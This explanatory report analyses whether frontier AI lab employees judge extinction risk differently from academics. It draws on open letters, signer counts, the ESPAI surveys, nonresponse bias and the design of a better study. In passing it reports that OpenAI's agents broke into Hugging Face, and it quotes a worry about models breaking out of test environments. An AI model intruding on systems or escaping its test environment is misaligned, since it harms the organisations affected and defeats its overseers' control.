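| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | A ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, and public support | Only in the preamble |
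| July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | US support for tools that could slow AI development | No, but loss of control is |

The March 2023 letter came mostly from people outside the frontier labs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, wrote it after consulting Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), over 1,500 professors had signed by the end of March. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* mentions engineers at DeepMind among the early signers, and Fortune (2023) names the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. Elon Musk also signed, and announced his AI company xAI less than four months later.

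Even the total number of signatories is uncertain. The institute's page of *FLI Open Letters* lists 31,810, but two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported more than 50,000 within two months of publication. False signatures may explain some of the difference, since the institute admitted that people had maliciously added names to the list.

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the students Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed. They heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. They wanted to make regulators and the public pay attention, or to give companies an excuse to be careful. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signer hadn't read the whole letter. The students report, without giving a count,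 that a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter.

This was coursework without peer review, and the students deliberately contacted extra people from MIT, so the 37 who replied may not be typical. Their replies still show that some experts sign letters whose main claims they reject. One very worried signer, James Koppel, argued that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build it, so his signature doesn't depend on a high probability either.

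The May 2023 statement was a single sentence about extinction, so its signers had less room to disagree with parts of it. They included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who ran the three leading labs, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Their signatures are good evidence that all five took the possibility of extinction seriously, but they can't show who was more worried, because all five endorsed the same sentence. Three years later, Altman called the chance that AI wipes out humanity "very low". As Peers remarked in *Why AI Scientists Are Freaking Us Out*, the statement was also a way to get attention.

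Current and former lab employees wrote the June 2024 letter themselves. The Hill counted 13 signers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, according to the New York Post (2024). Only five signers still worked at a lab: four anonymous OpenAI employees and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Russell, Hinton and Bengio endorsed the letter from outside the labs.

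*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that AI companies have substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how large the risks are. This supports the view that insiders know things academics and forecasters don't. But the signers were asking for permission to discuss that information, so the letter doesn't show whether the information would raise or lower an outsider's estimate.

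In September 2024, more than 100 current and former lab employees urged California's governor to sign SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so signers who still worked there were publicly disagreeing with their employers, which makes it more likely that they meant what they wrote. However, the letter was about severe harms such as biological attacks, which could kill many people without coming close to causing human extinction.

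The October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on superintelligence, was the most demanding of the six. It had over 50,000 signatories, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell, but not the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The absence of those three doesn't show that they saw less risk. Anthropic's Amodei had given his 25% estimate only a month earlier, and he had a separate reason not to sign, since a ban would have ended much of his company's work.

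### Who signed in July 2026?

"Pacing the Frontier" attracted far more lab employees than any earlier letter. A GitHub user copied the public list on the day it appeared (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The list then had 1,134 names or anonymous entries from about a dozen organisations. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison, and later rose to 1,386.

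Counts from the launch-day copy show how signers at each company behaved.

| Employer | Signers | Anonymous | Left a public comment | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 (24%) | 22 (4%) | Endorsed the letter |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 (18%) | 15 (5%) | Endorsed the letter |
| Google | 191 | 67 (35%) | 16 (8%) | Did not immediately comment |
| Meta | 62 | 11 (18%) | 14 (23%) | Declined to comment |
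| Others | 18 | 3 (17%) | 3 (17%) | Varied |
| **Total** | 1,134 | 267 (24%) | 70 (6%) | |

CNN's Hadas Gold (2026) reported the responses from Google and Meta in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The "others" include staff at Thinking Machines, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that xAI was conspicuously missing.

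Many signers were senior, including Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. But recruiters, account executives, a network engineer and a labour economist also signed. Surveys that find people through their publications would miss most of them.

Only employees of AI companies could sign, so the letter doesn't allow a direct comparison with academics. The two groups also overlap. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that Dawn Song, who signed as a vice president at Meta, is also a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. One signer works at EleutherAI, a nonprofit, so counting every name as a frontier lab employee would slightly overstate their number.

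### What does the request imply about risk?

People who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) agreed that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is a "real risk" that AI's abilities will then grow faster than people can understand or control. They also agreed that society may need the option to buy time, and that no company or country can easily slow down alone. They therefore wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down.

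The signatories did not call for a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The phrase "calling for a slowdown" in the headline of Gold's article is therefore stronger than the text they signed.

The phrase "real risk" rules out little more than a probability of zero. The risk in question is losing control of how AI develops, which need not end in catastrophe. Two people who both see a 30% chance of losing control could sign without hesitation and still disagree widely about the chance of existential catastrophe. If one expects 10% of such cases to end in existential catastrophe and the other expects 80%, their overall estimates from this cause are 3% and 24%.

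Wanting the option to slow down is reasonable even at much lower probabilities. An engineer who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 1%, and thinks the proposed tools would remove a tenth of that risk, would expect them to lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With about eight billion people alive, that amounts to saving eight million lives on average, which is a good reason to sign a letter. A colleague who puts the risk at 50% has even more reason to sign.

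Mowshowitz thinks the organisers chose the wording so that people with different views of the risk could agree. They separated preparing to slow down from actually doing it, wrote of "pacing" instead of a pause, and didn't spell out the threat to human survival. He considers this close to the best available trade-off between putting more in a letter and getting more people to sign it. The wording was probably good politics, but because it accommodates a range of opinions, a signature reveals less about what the signer believes.

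Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, disliked the result. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he complained that "emerging risks" could mean either models breaking out of test environments today or future AI replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought it should be ambiguous.

The signers' comments show that people with very different views of the risk could sign the same text. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called building AI smarter than humans, without knowing how to control it, "insane and suicidal". Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. At Meta, Michael Tontchev compared facing a superintelligence to a chess game that humans would lose, while Nate Kratzer thought the most likely outcomes were good. An anonymous Google employee wanted more time to understand AI "even if the risk is very low".

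None of the 70 comments gives a probability of catastrophe. About six refer directly to human survival, existential risk or the disempowerment of humanity, and several more to keeping control of AI. Others concern cyberattacks, concentrated power, jobs or the environment. Someone who didn't mention extinction may still think it fairly likely, as with the UCL survey's question about people's main worry. The comments may also not represent the signers as a whole, since only 6% of them chose to write one.

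### What share of a company signed?

On the evening of the launch, the AI researcher Andrew Trask divided the number of signers at three companies by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces his figures.

| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
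| **All three** | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

Both the employee count and the signer count are rough. LinkedIn's count includes former employees who haven't updated their profiles and misses employees without one. The share would be 12.1% if Anthropic had 4,500 employees and 8.4% if it had 6,500. Trask counted signers by searching the website for each company's name, which could count someone twice if the name appears in both their job title and their employer. With the 533 signers in akrolsmir's copy, the share would be 9.6%.

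The 1.9% figure for Google has a larger problem because the 199 signers include people in Google Cloud and other parts of the company, while the 10,219 employees are all at DeepMind. The share for DeepMind alone must be lower, and the share for all of Google, which has well over 100,000 employees, would be below 0.2%.

If everyone who signed the letter agreed with it, at least 9.8% of Anthropic's staff agreed. The true share could be anywhere between that and nearly 100%, because the other 5,021 employees gave no answer. Unlike a survey, the letter offered no way to record disagreement, so an employee who didn't sign may have disagreed with it or may have agreed but been on holiday.

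A signature doesn't guarantee that the signer agrees with the whole text. The 2023 interviews show that people sometimes sign texts they mostly reject, though this is less likely when the text is only three short paragraphs. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed although he doubted that automated AI research was the right thing, or the only thing, for the government to learn to pace.

The share of employees who sign also doesn't show how many think a catastrophe is likely. Two labs with 1,000 staff each could have the same share of signers but different numbers of employees who put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more.

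| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Worried staff | 200 | 800 |
| Worried staff who sign | 60 | 88 |
| Other staff who sign | 38 | 10 |
| **Share of all staff who sign** | 9.8% | 9.8% |

Suppose lab B has four times as many worried people as lab A, but the same share of its staff signs. This could happen if worried people at lab B are more reluctant to sign, perhaps because their managers disapprove. To infer beliefs from signatures, we would need to know how likely worried and unworried people are to sign, and nobody has measured this.

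The same problem affects comparisons between companies. The share of staff who signed was about three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI, far too large a gap for headcount errors to explain. Anthropic's staff may be more worried, which would fit its reputation for attracting people who care about safety. But Anthropic's chief executive had also signed, while OpenAI's had not. The letter may also have circulated more widely inside Anthropic, and the two companies may employ different proportions of researchers and sales staff.

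### Why might people sign a letter they don't fully believe?

The clearest alternative explanation for the signatures is that employers approved of the letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic said it supported the petition and noted that its chief executive, several co-founders and senior staff had signed. Employees who signed at either company were agreeing with its leaders, and their colleagues could see who had signed.

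There is no direct evidence that employees were pressured to sign, and the anonymous signatures suggest that pressure doesn't explain every signature, because people who hide their names get little credit from colleagues. Even if every named signer at Anthropic signed only to please management, another 128 employees, about 2.3% of the staff, signed anonymously.

Meta didn't endorse the letter, and on the day it came out Mark Zuckerberg criticised rival labs for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports. Only 62 Meta employees had signed, but they were more than five times as likely as Anthropic's signers to leave a comment. People who sign without their employer's encouragement may feel more strongly, in which case a signature from Meta is stronger evidence of concern than one from Anthropic. Another possible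 explanation is that the organisers recruited Meta's signers personally and asked them for comments.

Google fits the pattern less well. Its signers were the most likely to stay anonymous, and they may have been nervous because their employer hadn't taken a position. But Meta hadn't endorsed the letter either, and its signers stayed anonymous no more often than OpenAI's.

Other signers had political aims that don't depend on a particular level of risk. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted more public information about how companies train and use their models. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation, partly because of AI's effects on jobs, democracy and the environment. Dylan Moore of OpenAI supported the letter's goal but insisted that the United States keep its lead.

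A letter can also show people that others agree with them. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once staff at every lab, in the US and China, saw that the rest also wanted to slow down. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing. Staff at Google and OpenAI had earlier signed a letter about military AI whose stated purpose was to create "shared understanding and solidarity", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Someone with this motive might sign even if they were only mildly worried, because showing agreement depends on how many people sign.

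The Next Web reports that critics often accuse large labs of using safety letters to keep out competitors. It also quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, who said that the companies "could just stop". His objection has some force for Amodei, who can delay a model, but very little for a recruiter or a data engineer. The signers had already answered it by writing that any company that slows down alone puts itself at a competitive disadvantage.

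The letter's timing probably also affected how many people signed. It appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and at least one signer cited the attack as a clear warning. David Krueger, who founded the AI safety nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that many signers probably felt a general unease that had several causes. In a quieter month, fewer people might have signed, even if their long-run risk estimates were the same.

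### What does it mean when someone doesn't sign?

A missing signature is even harder to interpret. Altman was not on the launch-day list, although his company had helped with the wording and he had publicly discussed the need to slow down. Hassabis wasn't on it either, although one of his employees wrote in her comment that he supported having the ability to slow down. Their absence is therefore weak evidence of their views, and an unknown engineer's absence is even weaker evidence.

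Some employees may not have signed because they were afraid to. The 2024 signers complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns, and nearly half of them signed anonymously. Signing was presumably much safer at Anthropic and OpenAI in July 2026, but an employee on a work visa, or one hoping for promotion under a sceptical manager, might still have decided not to. Letting people sign anonymously reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since they may not trust the organisers to keep their names secret.

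Some staff may never have seen the letter or cared enough to open it. Others may have disliked the wording, though some of them may still have been worried. Someone who shares Soares's view could have refused because the letter was too weak, and someone else because they feared it would help China or put control of AI in too few hands. Several people who did sign had related doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that trying to pace AI development could do more harm than good unless people planned it carefully.

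Non-signers probably include some of the most worried people at the labs as well as some of the least worried. Signers may be more worried than their colleagues on average, since someone who thinks the subject is nonsense has little reason to sign. Three signers fit that pattern. Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon both spoke out in September, and Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that labs must coordinate "to survive". But these three attracted attention because they were so worried, so their views don't show how worried the other thousand signers are.

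### Letters from people who reject the focus on extinction

Some researchers have signed joint statements disputing the focus on catastrophic risk. Days after the 2023 pause letter, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, published a reply. They argued that the letter drew attention to imagined future disasters and away from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and reproducing social biases.

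Bender and McMillan-Major were at the University of Washington, Gebru ran an independent research institute, and Mitchell worked at Hugging Face, so none of them was then a frontier lab insider. But Gebru and Mitchell had led an AI ethics team at Google until the company forced them out. Experience inside a large AI company evidently doesn't lead everyone to worry about extinction.

In July 2023, BCS, a British professional body for computing, published a much larger letter with more than 1,300 signatures. The signers, who came from business, universities and public bodies, called AI a force for good and not an existential threat to humanity. The letter shows that many people who work with computers reject the extinction argument, but most of the signers, like the industry group in ESPAI, did not train frontier models.

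No comparable letter has come from lab employees. Its absence is weak evidence that few of them think the danger is exaggerated, because people who hold that view have less reason to organise. They can go on working, and a public statement would put them at odds with the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees at Meta would have faced less conflict with their leadership, since Zuckerberg's opinion is closer to that view.

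In July 2026, a week before "Pacing the Frontier", Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed a statement in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to The Next Web, the statement presents openness as the path to safety. Willison noted that Anthropic did not sign. These choices are easier to explain by the companies' commercial interests than by anyone's estimate of extinction risk, since Nvidia sells chips to those who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Signing both letters would not be contradictory, because a Meta engineer could want AI models to be open and still want governments to have a way of slowing down the most advanced ones.

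## Who answers these surveys, and who counts as a lab insider?

ESPAI, the best-known survey of AI researchers, invites people who publish at certain AI venues, which leaves out much of the staff at frontier labs. Company researchers who are invited are less likely to respond than academics. Most studies group the few lab employees who do respond into a larger category called "industry". Any of these steps could hide a real difference between lab insiders and academics.

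### Whom does ESPAI invite?

A sampling frame is the list of people a survey tries to reach. Grace and colleagues built theirs for the 2023 edition of ESPAI by listing everyone who had published in 2022 at five AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, then searching for their email addresses.

| Stage | People | Share of working addresses |
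|---|---|---|
| Names collected | About 21,800 | |
| Addresses found | 20,066 | |
| Working addresses | 18,459 | 100% |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 18% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 15% |
| Finished | 2,650 | 14% |

The usually cited response rate of 15% includes anyone who answered at least one question, according to AI Impacts' wiki. The rate falls to about 13% if authors whom the organisers couldn't reach by email are counted as non-respondents.

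One advantage of this frame is that outsiders can see exactly who was eligible. Eligibility for the Delphi study is less clear. Saeri and colleagues could track invitations for only two of their recruitment channels. They invited 826 experts through those two, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation through the other channels, so the panel as a whole has no response rate.

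Even a clear rule can be misapplied. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* uses a reduced 2024 sample because some people were invited by mistake.

ESPAI's frame misses lab employees who don't write papers, such as recruiters, lawyers and many engineers. It also misses researchers whose employers keep their results secret or publish them elsewhere. For example, OpenAI released its 2023 GPT-4 technical report itself and left out the model's size and training method.

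The organisers' view that frontier labs are underrepresented is a judgement, not based on a count of lab authors, so it doesn't show how many the survey misses. The sampling frame does include some lab authors. Neel Nanda, who was at Google DeepMind by June 2024, is among the respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey who agreed to be named.

The survey took place in October 2023 but selected people to invite based on papers from 2022. A doctoral student who published in 2022 and joined OpenAI the next summer could receive an invitation, but not an engineer who had worked there for five years without publishing. The lab staff in the sample may therefore have worked at a lab for less time than their colleagues.

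### Do company researchers answer less often?

Grace and colleagues compared the 369 respondents whose workplaces they had looked up with a random sample of 589 non-respondents. The two groups differed most in the share working in industry. The 2024 preprint describes people in industry as "61% as likely to respond as the base rate", while the journal version says they were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The first figure implies that about 9% of industry authors responded and the second about 10%, compared with 15% of all authors.

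The journal version's abstract says that most groups responded at similar rates, which plays down the lower rate for industry. LEAP's organisers also found that staff at top AI labs were less likely than other experts to accept an invitation.

A low response rate in industry makes the industry sample smaller. Suppose 100 of a lab's 2,000 employees had published at the six venues. With a 10% response rate, ten would answer the survey, and only about five would get the main question about extinction. The low rate doesn't by itself make a comparison with academia misleading, because each sector has its own median.

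The comparison is misleading if the company researchers who answer have different views from those who don't. Looking up people's employers or citation counts can't reveal this nonresponse bias.

### How much could the missing answers matter?

In the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction. About 15% of the authors the invitation reached answered. Based on these answers alone, the share of all authors reached who would give such an estimate could be anywhere from about 6% (38% of 15%), if no nonrespondents would, to about 91%, if all of them would.

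The true share is probably far from both ends, because each would require a very unlikely gap in response rates. A share of 6% would mean that every worried author answered the survey but only a tenth of the others did, and a share of 91% would mean that every unworried author answered but only 6% of the worried ones did. People ignore surveys for many reasons that have little to do with their views on extinction, such as a deadline, a spam filter or a dislike of unsolicited email.

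A more useful calculation asks how much more or less likely worried authors were to respond than the others.

| Worried authors' response rate, compared with other authors' | True share who are worried |
|---|---|
| Five times as high | 11% |
| Twice as high | 23% |
| The same | 38% |
| Half as high | 55% |
| One fifth as high | 75% |

If worry affected response rates about as much as working in industry did, the true share would be between roughly a quarter and a half. Grace and colleagues' main claim, that many AI researchers see a serious risk, would still hold with an error of that size.

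The comparison between industry and academia is more easily distorted by who responds. Suppose 38% of respondents in each sector are worried, but worried academics are twice as likely to respond as other academics, while worried company researchers are half as likely to respond as their colleagues, perhaps because they don't want to criticise their employer's work. The true shares would then be 23% in academia and 55% in industry. These response rates are hypothetical, but two sectors can have the same survey results and still hold very different views.

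### Why AI Impacts thinks the bias is small

AI Impacts argues in its FAQ that few people could have chosen whether to take part based on their views about extinction, since the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Grace also deliberately kept the invitations to the first survey, in 2016, uninformative. Nearly four times as many people ignored that survey as answered its question about long-run outcomes.

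In 2023, the organisers also offered people $50 to complete a survey that took a median of 16 minutes. They first tested the offer on a random 5% of the addresses and compared them with another 5% who got no offer. Payment substantially raised the response rate, so they extended it to everyone. Money gives people with no interest in the topic a reason to answer. But $50 is probably more attractive to a doctoral student than to a well-paid lab engineer, so it might have widened the gap in response rates between academia and industry.

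About 95% of the people who started the survey reached the end, and 96% of those who saw a typical question answered it. AI Impacts argues that if many researchers had avoided the survey because they disliked questions about extinction, more respondents would have quit on reaching those questions. This is reasonable, although someone who was annoyed by them but had already answered half the survey might still finish for the $50.

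Many more people dropped out of the 2022 edition, and only 73% of respondents finished it. Of its 738 respondents, 559 answered the question about long-run outcomes, and 48% of those were worried. If none of the other 179 were worried, the share among all respondents would have been 36%, slightly below the 38% in 2023. Dropouts could therefore explain the apparent fall in worry between the two editions, but only if nearly everyone who dropped out was unworried.

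Recipients may also have recognised the organisers, who have links to the AI safety community, and this may have affected who responded. In 2022, Grace tried invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford, MIRI and AI Impacts, and some with none. Each combination of logos got a response rate of 8% or 9% before reminders. She cautions that this wasn't a careful experiment. Similar response rates also don't show that the same kinds of people responded, since MIRI's logo could have attracted some worried researchers and put off an equal number of sceptics.

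Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so AI safety enthusiasts can't have made up most of the sample. The most convincing evidence against selection bias comes from respondents who had thought about these impacts little or very little. They are unlikely to have taken the survey because of the topic, yet their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

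This is good evidence that enthusiasts didn't produce the 5% median. It is weaker evidence about sceptics who knew the arguments and refused to take part. If they had answered, they might have lowered the 9% median among people who had thought a lot about the question.

### What do the critics say?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to answer, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He thought that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that most respondents weren't doing a careful risk analysis.

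Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey but later regretted it. He objected that it invited baseless speculation about extinction without specifying how extinction would happen. His answers presumably still count, so a high completion rate doesn't mean respondents approved of the questions.

Dietterich clearly refused to take part because of his views, but one case doesn't show how common this was. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. They could see at most the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Even if all 492 had left in protest and none were worried, including them would lower the share of worried respondents only from 38% to about 32%.

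Others may have refused without opening the survey. In 2024, the organisers gave people a link to explain why they didn't want to take part. Twelve replied, and two said one of their reasons was that such research might have bad consequences, such as helping campaigns to slow AI down. AI Impacts suggests that views like these could account for roughly 10% of non-respondents. If so, and if none of those people were worried, the 2023 share would fall from 38% to about 35%.

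That estimate is very rough because it rests on two cases in twelve. The true proportion could easily be anywhere from 2% to nearly half, even if the twelve were a random sample, which they weren't. Even under the extreme assumption that half of all non-respondents refused because of their views and none of them were worried, about 22% of AI authors would still give at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

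Margaret Mitchell, then at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the survey's sampling frame left out the main conferences on AI ethics, where researchers might be more concerned about present harms. She had ignored her own invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that busy senior people were less likely to respond. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to respond as the average author, though seniority made little difference to the answers.

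Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism. AI Impacts replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it has little incentive to please funders, and that it spends much of the money on payments meant to reduce bias. Funding is more likely to affect which questions are in a survey than who answers a vague email about AI progress.

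Selection bias could also work in the opposite direction from the one critics usually fear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. These researchers might expect rapid progress, great benefits or both, so it is unclear whether including fewer of them would raise or lower estimates of extinction risk.

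A 2019 survey of similar researchers gives a rough check on ESPAI. Baobao Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors, and 524 took part. Grace and colleagues report that the median probability these respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in every edition of ESPAI from 2016 to 2023. The survey's 20% response rate was close to ESPAI's, so response rate doesn't explain the lower median. The difference could come from who chose to answer, what else each survey asked, or respondents' habit of giving round numbers.

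### What happens when an audience selects itself?

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a Harvard survey from March 2026, conducted at a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Nate Soares of MIRI co-wrote. Soares ran the survey with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. About 180 people attended, and 129 (72%) completed a survey before the talk. That is nearly five times ESPAI's response rate, but the audience is much less representative of any wider population because its members chose to attend.

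The analysis covers the 89 people with matched answers from before and after the event. Their mean estimate was 50.5% before the event, and their median rose one band afterwards, to 60–80%. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from ESPAI, but the two surveys differed in several ways.

| | ESPAI, main question | Harvard event |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Authors at six AI venues | Mostly people working outside academia or retired |
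| Invitation | Personal email that didn't mention risk | Publicity for a talk about AI and extinction |
| Stated assumption | None | AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention" |
| Possible answers | Any percentage | Seven bands |
| Date | October 2023 | March 2026 |
| Median | 5% | 40–60% |

The assumption probably raised the Harvard estimates, because it excludes futures in which governments intervene to prevent a disaster. The answer bands may also have affected the estimates, since the middle option, 40–60%, was labelled "roughly a coin flip" and is an easy choice for someone who has no idea. ESPAI asked respondents to come up with their own number.

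Another question asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. It gives better evidence of self-selection because other surveys used the same wording. Before the event, 93% of the matched participants agreed, compared with 70% of US voters in July 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The passage of time may explain part of the difference from the undergraduates, but probably not all of it.

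Kestin and Soares found no significant difference between the 25 participants affiliated with academia and the other 64. The sample was too small to detect a modest difference, and self-selection could also have hidden one. If only people who already take the risk seriously attend, the professors and engineers among them may agree with each other much more than professors and engineers in general do. The same could happen in a survey that lab staff and academics hear about through the AI safety community.

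### Which employer counts?

Even a study with a perfect sample needs a rule for deciding who is a lab insider. ESPAI's organisers classified their random samples using what Grace and colleagues call their "best guesses" from public information. LEAP classifies people by their current employer. Reasonable rules can classify the same person differently, as these invented examples for a survey held in October 2023 show.

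| Person | Employer on a 2022 paper | Employer when surveyed | Worked at a lab in the past two years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student who joined OpenAI in June 2023 | University | Frontier lab | Yes |
| Anthropic researcher who moved to a nonprofit in September 2023 | Frontier lab | Nonprofit | Yes |
| Professor who has long worked one day a week at Google DeepMind | University, lab or both | University, lab or both | Yes |
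| Google engineer who has only worked on maps | Google | Google | Depends on whether all of Google counts |

The best definition of an insider depends on the purpose of the comparison. It makes sense to count people who left a lab last month, and to exclude an engineer who works on maps, if the goal is to learn whether access to unreleased models changes people's estimates. Their current employer matters more if the question is whether a salary from a lab makes people less willing to report high estimates.

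Some respondents won't say where they work, as in Bensinger's survey of safety researchers. They may have good reason, especially in a group as small as the nine Delphi experts from frontier AI companies. If a public file listed each expert's employer type, country and years of experience, colleagues might work out who gave which answer. Omitting employer information protects respondents but prevents anyone from comparing lab staff with academics, while including it could make lab staff more cautious about what they say.

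### How a broad industry group hides lab staff

Combining lab staff with other company researchers makes any difference between labs and universities look smaller. About 26% of LEAP's industry group worked for five leading companies. Suppose those lab staff gave an average probability of catastrophe of 20%, while the rest of the industry group and the academics each averaged 8%. The industry group's average would be about 11%, so a 12-point difference between lab staff and academics would look like a 3-point difference between industry and academia.

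A median can hide the difference completely, because high answers from 26 people in 100 need not change the middle one.

Diluted differences also take much larger samples to detect. The next table keeps the averages of 20% and 8% and assumes that answers have a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, as they did on ESPAI's main extinction question. The last column shows how many people each sector needs for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

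| Lab staff's share of the industry group | Industry average | Gap with academia | People needed in each sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 12 points | About 60 |
| 50% | 14% | 6 points | About 230 |
| 26% | 11.1% | 3.1 points | About 850 |
| 10% | 9.2% | 1.2 points | About 5,800 |
| 5% | 8.6% | 0.6 points | About 23,000 |

Lab staff could easily be 10% or less of the industry respondents in ESPAI. If so, detecting a 12-point difference between labs and universities would take thousands of company researchers. If the survey identified lab employees separately, about 60 of them and 60 academics would be enough.

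An analyst can work backwards from the industry average to estimate the average for lab staff, but small errors in her assumptions can produce large errors in the estimate. In the 26% example, if she assumed that other company researchers average 6% when they actually average 8%, she would conclude that lab staff average about 26% instead of 20%.

### What would a better study look like?

A better study would start from staff lists instead of publications. Several frontier labs would give an independent survey organisation a list of everyone they employ, with job titles. The organisation would draw a random sample of, say, 300 people, including enough safety researchers, other researchers and non-technical staff to report each group's results separately. It would also draw 300 machine learning academics from university staff lists, and ask the lab staff and the academics the same questions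 in the same month.

The samples are small enough that the organisers could follow up with people who didn't answer. If 70% of each group responded, the study could reliably detect a difference of about six percentage points between their averages. Missing answers would also leave less uncertainty. If 38% of respondents were worried, the share of the whole group who were worried would have to be between 27% and 57%, instead of 6% and 91%.

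The organisers could narrow this further by choosing 30 of the 90 non-respondents in each group at random and offering them much more money. If most of the 30 agreed, their answers could stand in for those of all 90. AI Impacts suggests something similar for ESPAI, paying some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect. If the larger payment brought in less worried people, that would suggest that an ordinary survey overstates how worried researchers are.

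The survey would ask respondents to list all their current employers, the date each job began, and any lab jobs they held in the previous two years, and to say whether they have access to unreleased models. The organisers would choose their main definition of a lab insider before seeing the answers, then check whether other reasonable definitions changed the result.

To protect respondents, the organisation would keep individual answers to itself, combine results across labs, and publish nothing for groups of fewer than about 20 people. It could add further protection with randomised response, in which each person privately flips a coin before being asked whether they put the risk at 10% or more. They say yes if it lands heads and answer truthfully if it lands tails, so a yes reveals little about any individual. But if 65% of people say yes, about 50 percentage points come from heads and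 the other 15 from the half who answered truthfully, which means about 30% of the group put the risk at 10% or more. This method roughly doubles the margin of error.

The labs might refuse to provide staff lists, and employees might not trust a survey their employer helped arrange. As an easier first step, ESPAI could ask respondents whether they work at a frontier lab and publish those employees' results separately. If lab employees made up 3% of a sample the size of the 2023 one, about 40 would answer the main extinction question, enough to detect a difference of around ten percentage points between them and academics. The survey would still miss lab employees who don't publish.

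## Are the probabilities answers to the same question?

The probabilities mostly answer different questions. The main studies differ in the events, causes and deadlines they specify, and some tell respondents to assume something about the future. These differences matter a lot when someone compares a lab researcher's public estimate with a survey of academics, but less when two groups answer the same question in one study, as industry and academic authors did in ESPAI.

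### The wordings side by side

| Source | Event | Cause | Time span | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, main version | "Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | "Future AI advances" | None | None |
| ESPAI, loss-of-control version | Same as the main version | "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | None |
| ESPAI, version with a deadline | Same as the main version | "Future AI advances" | Next 100 years | None |
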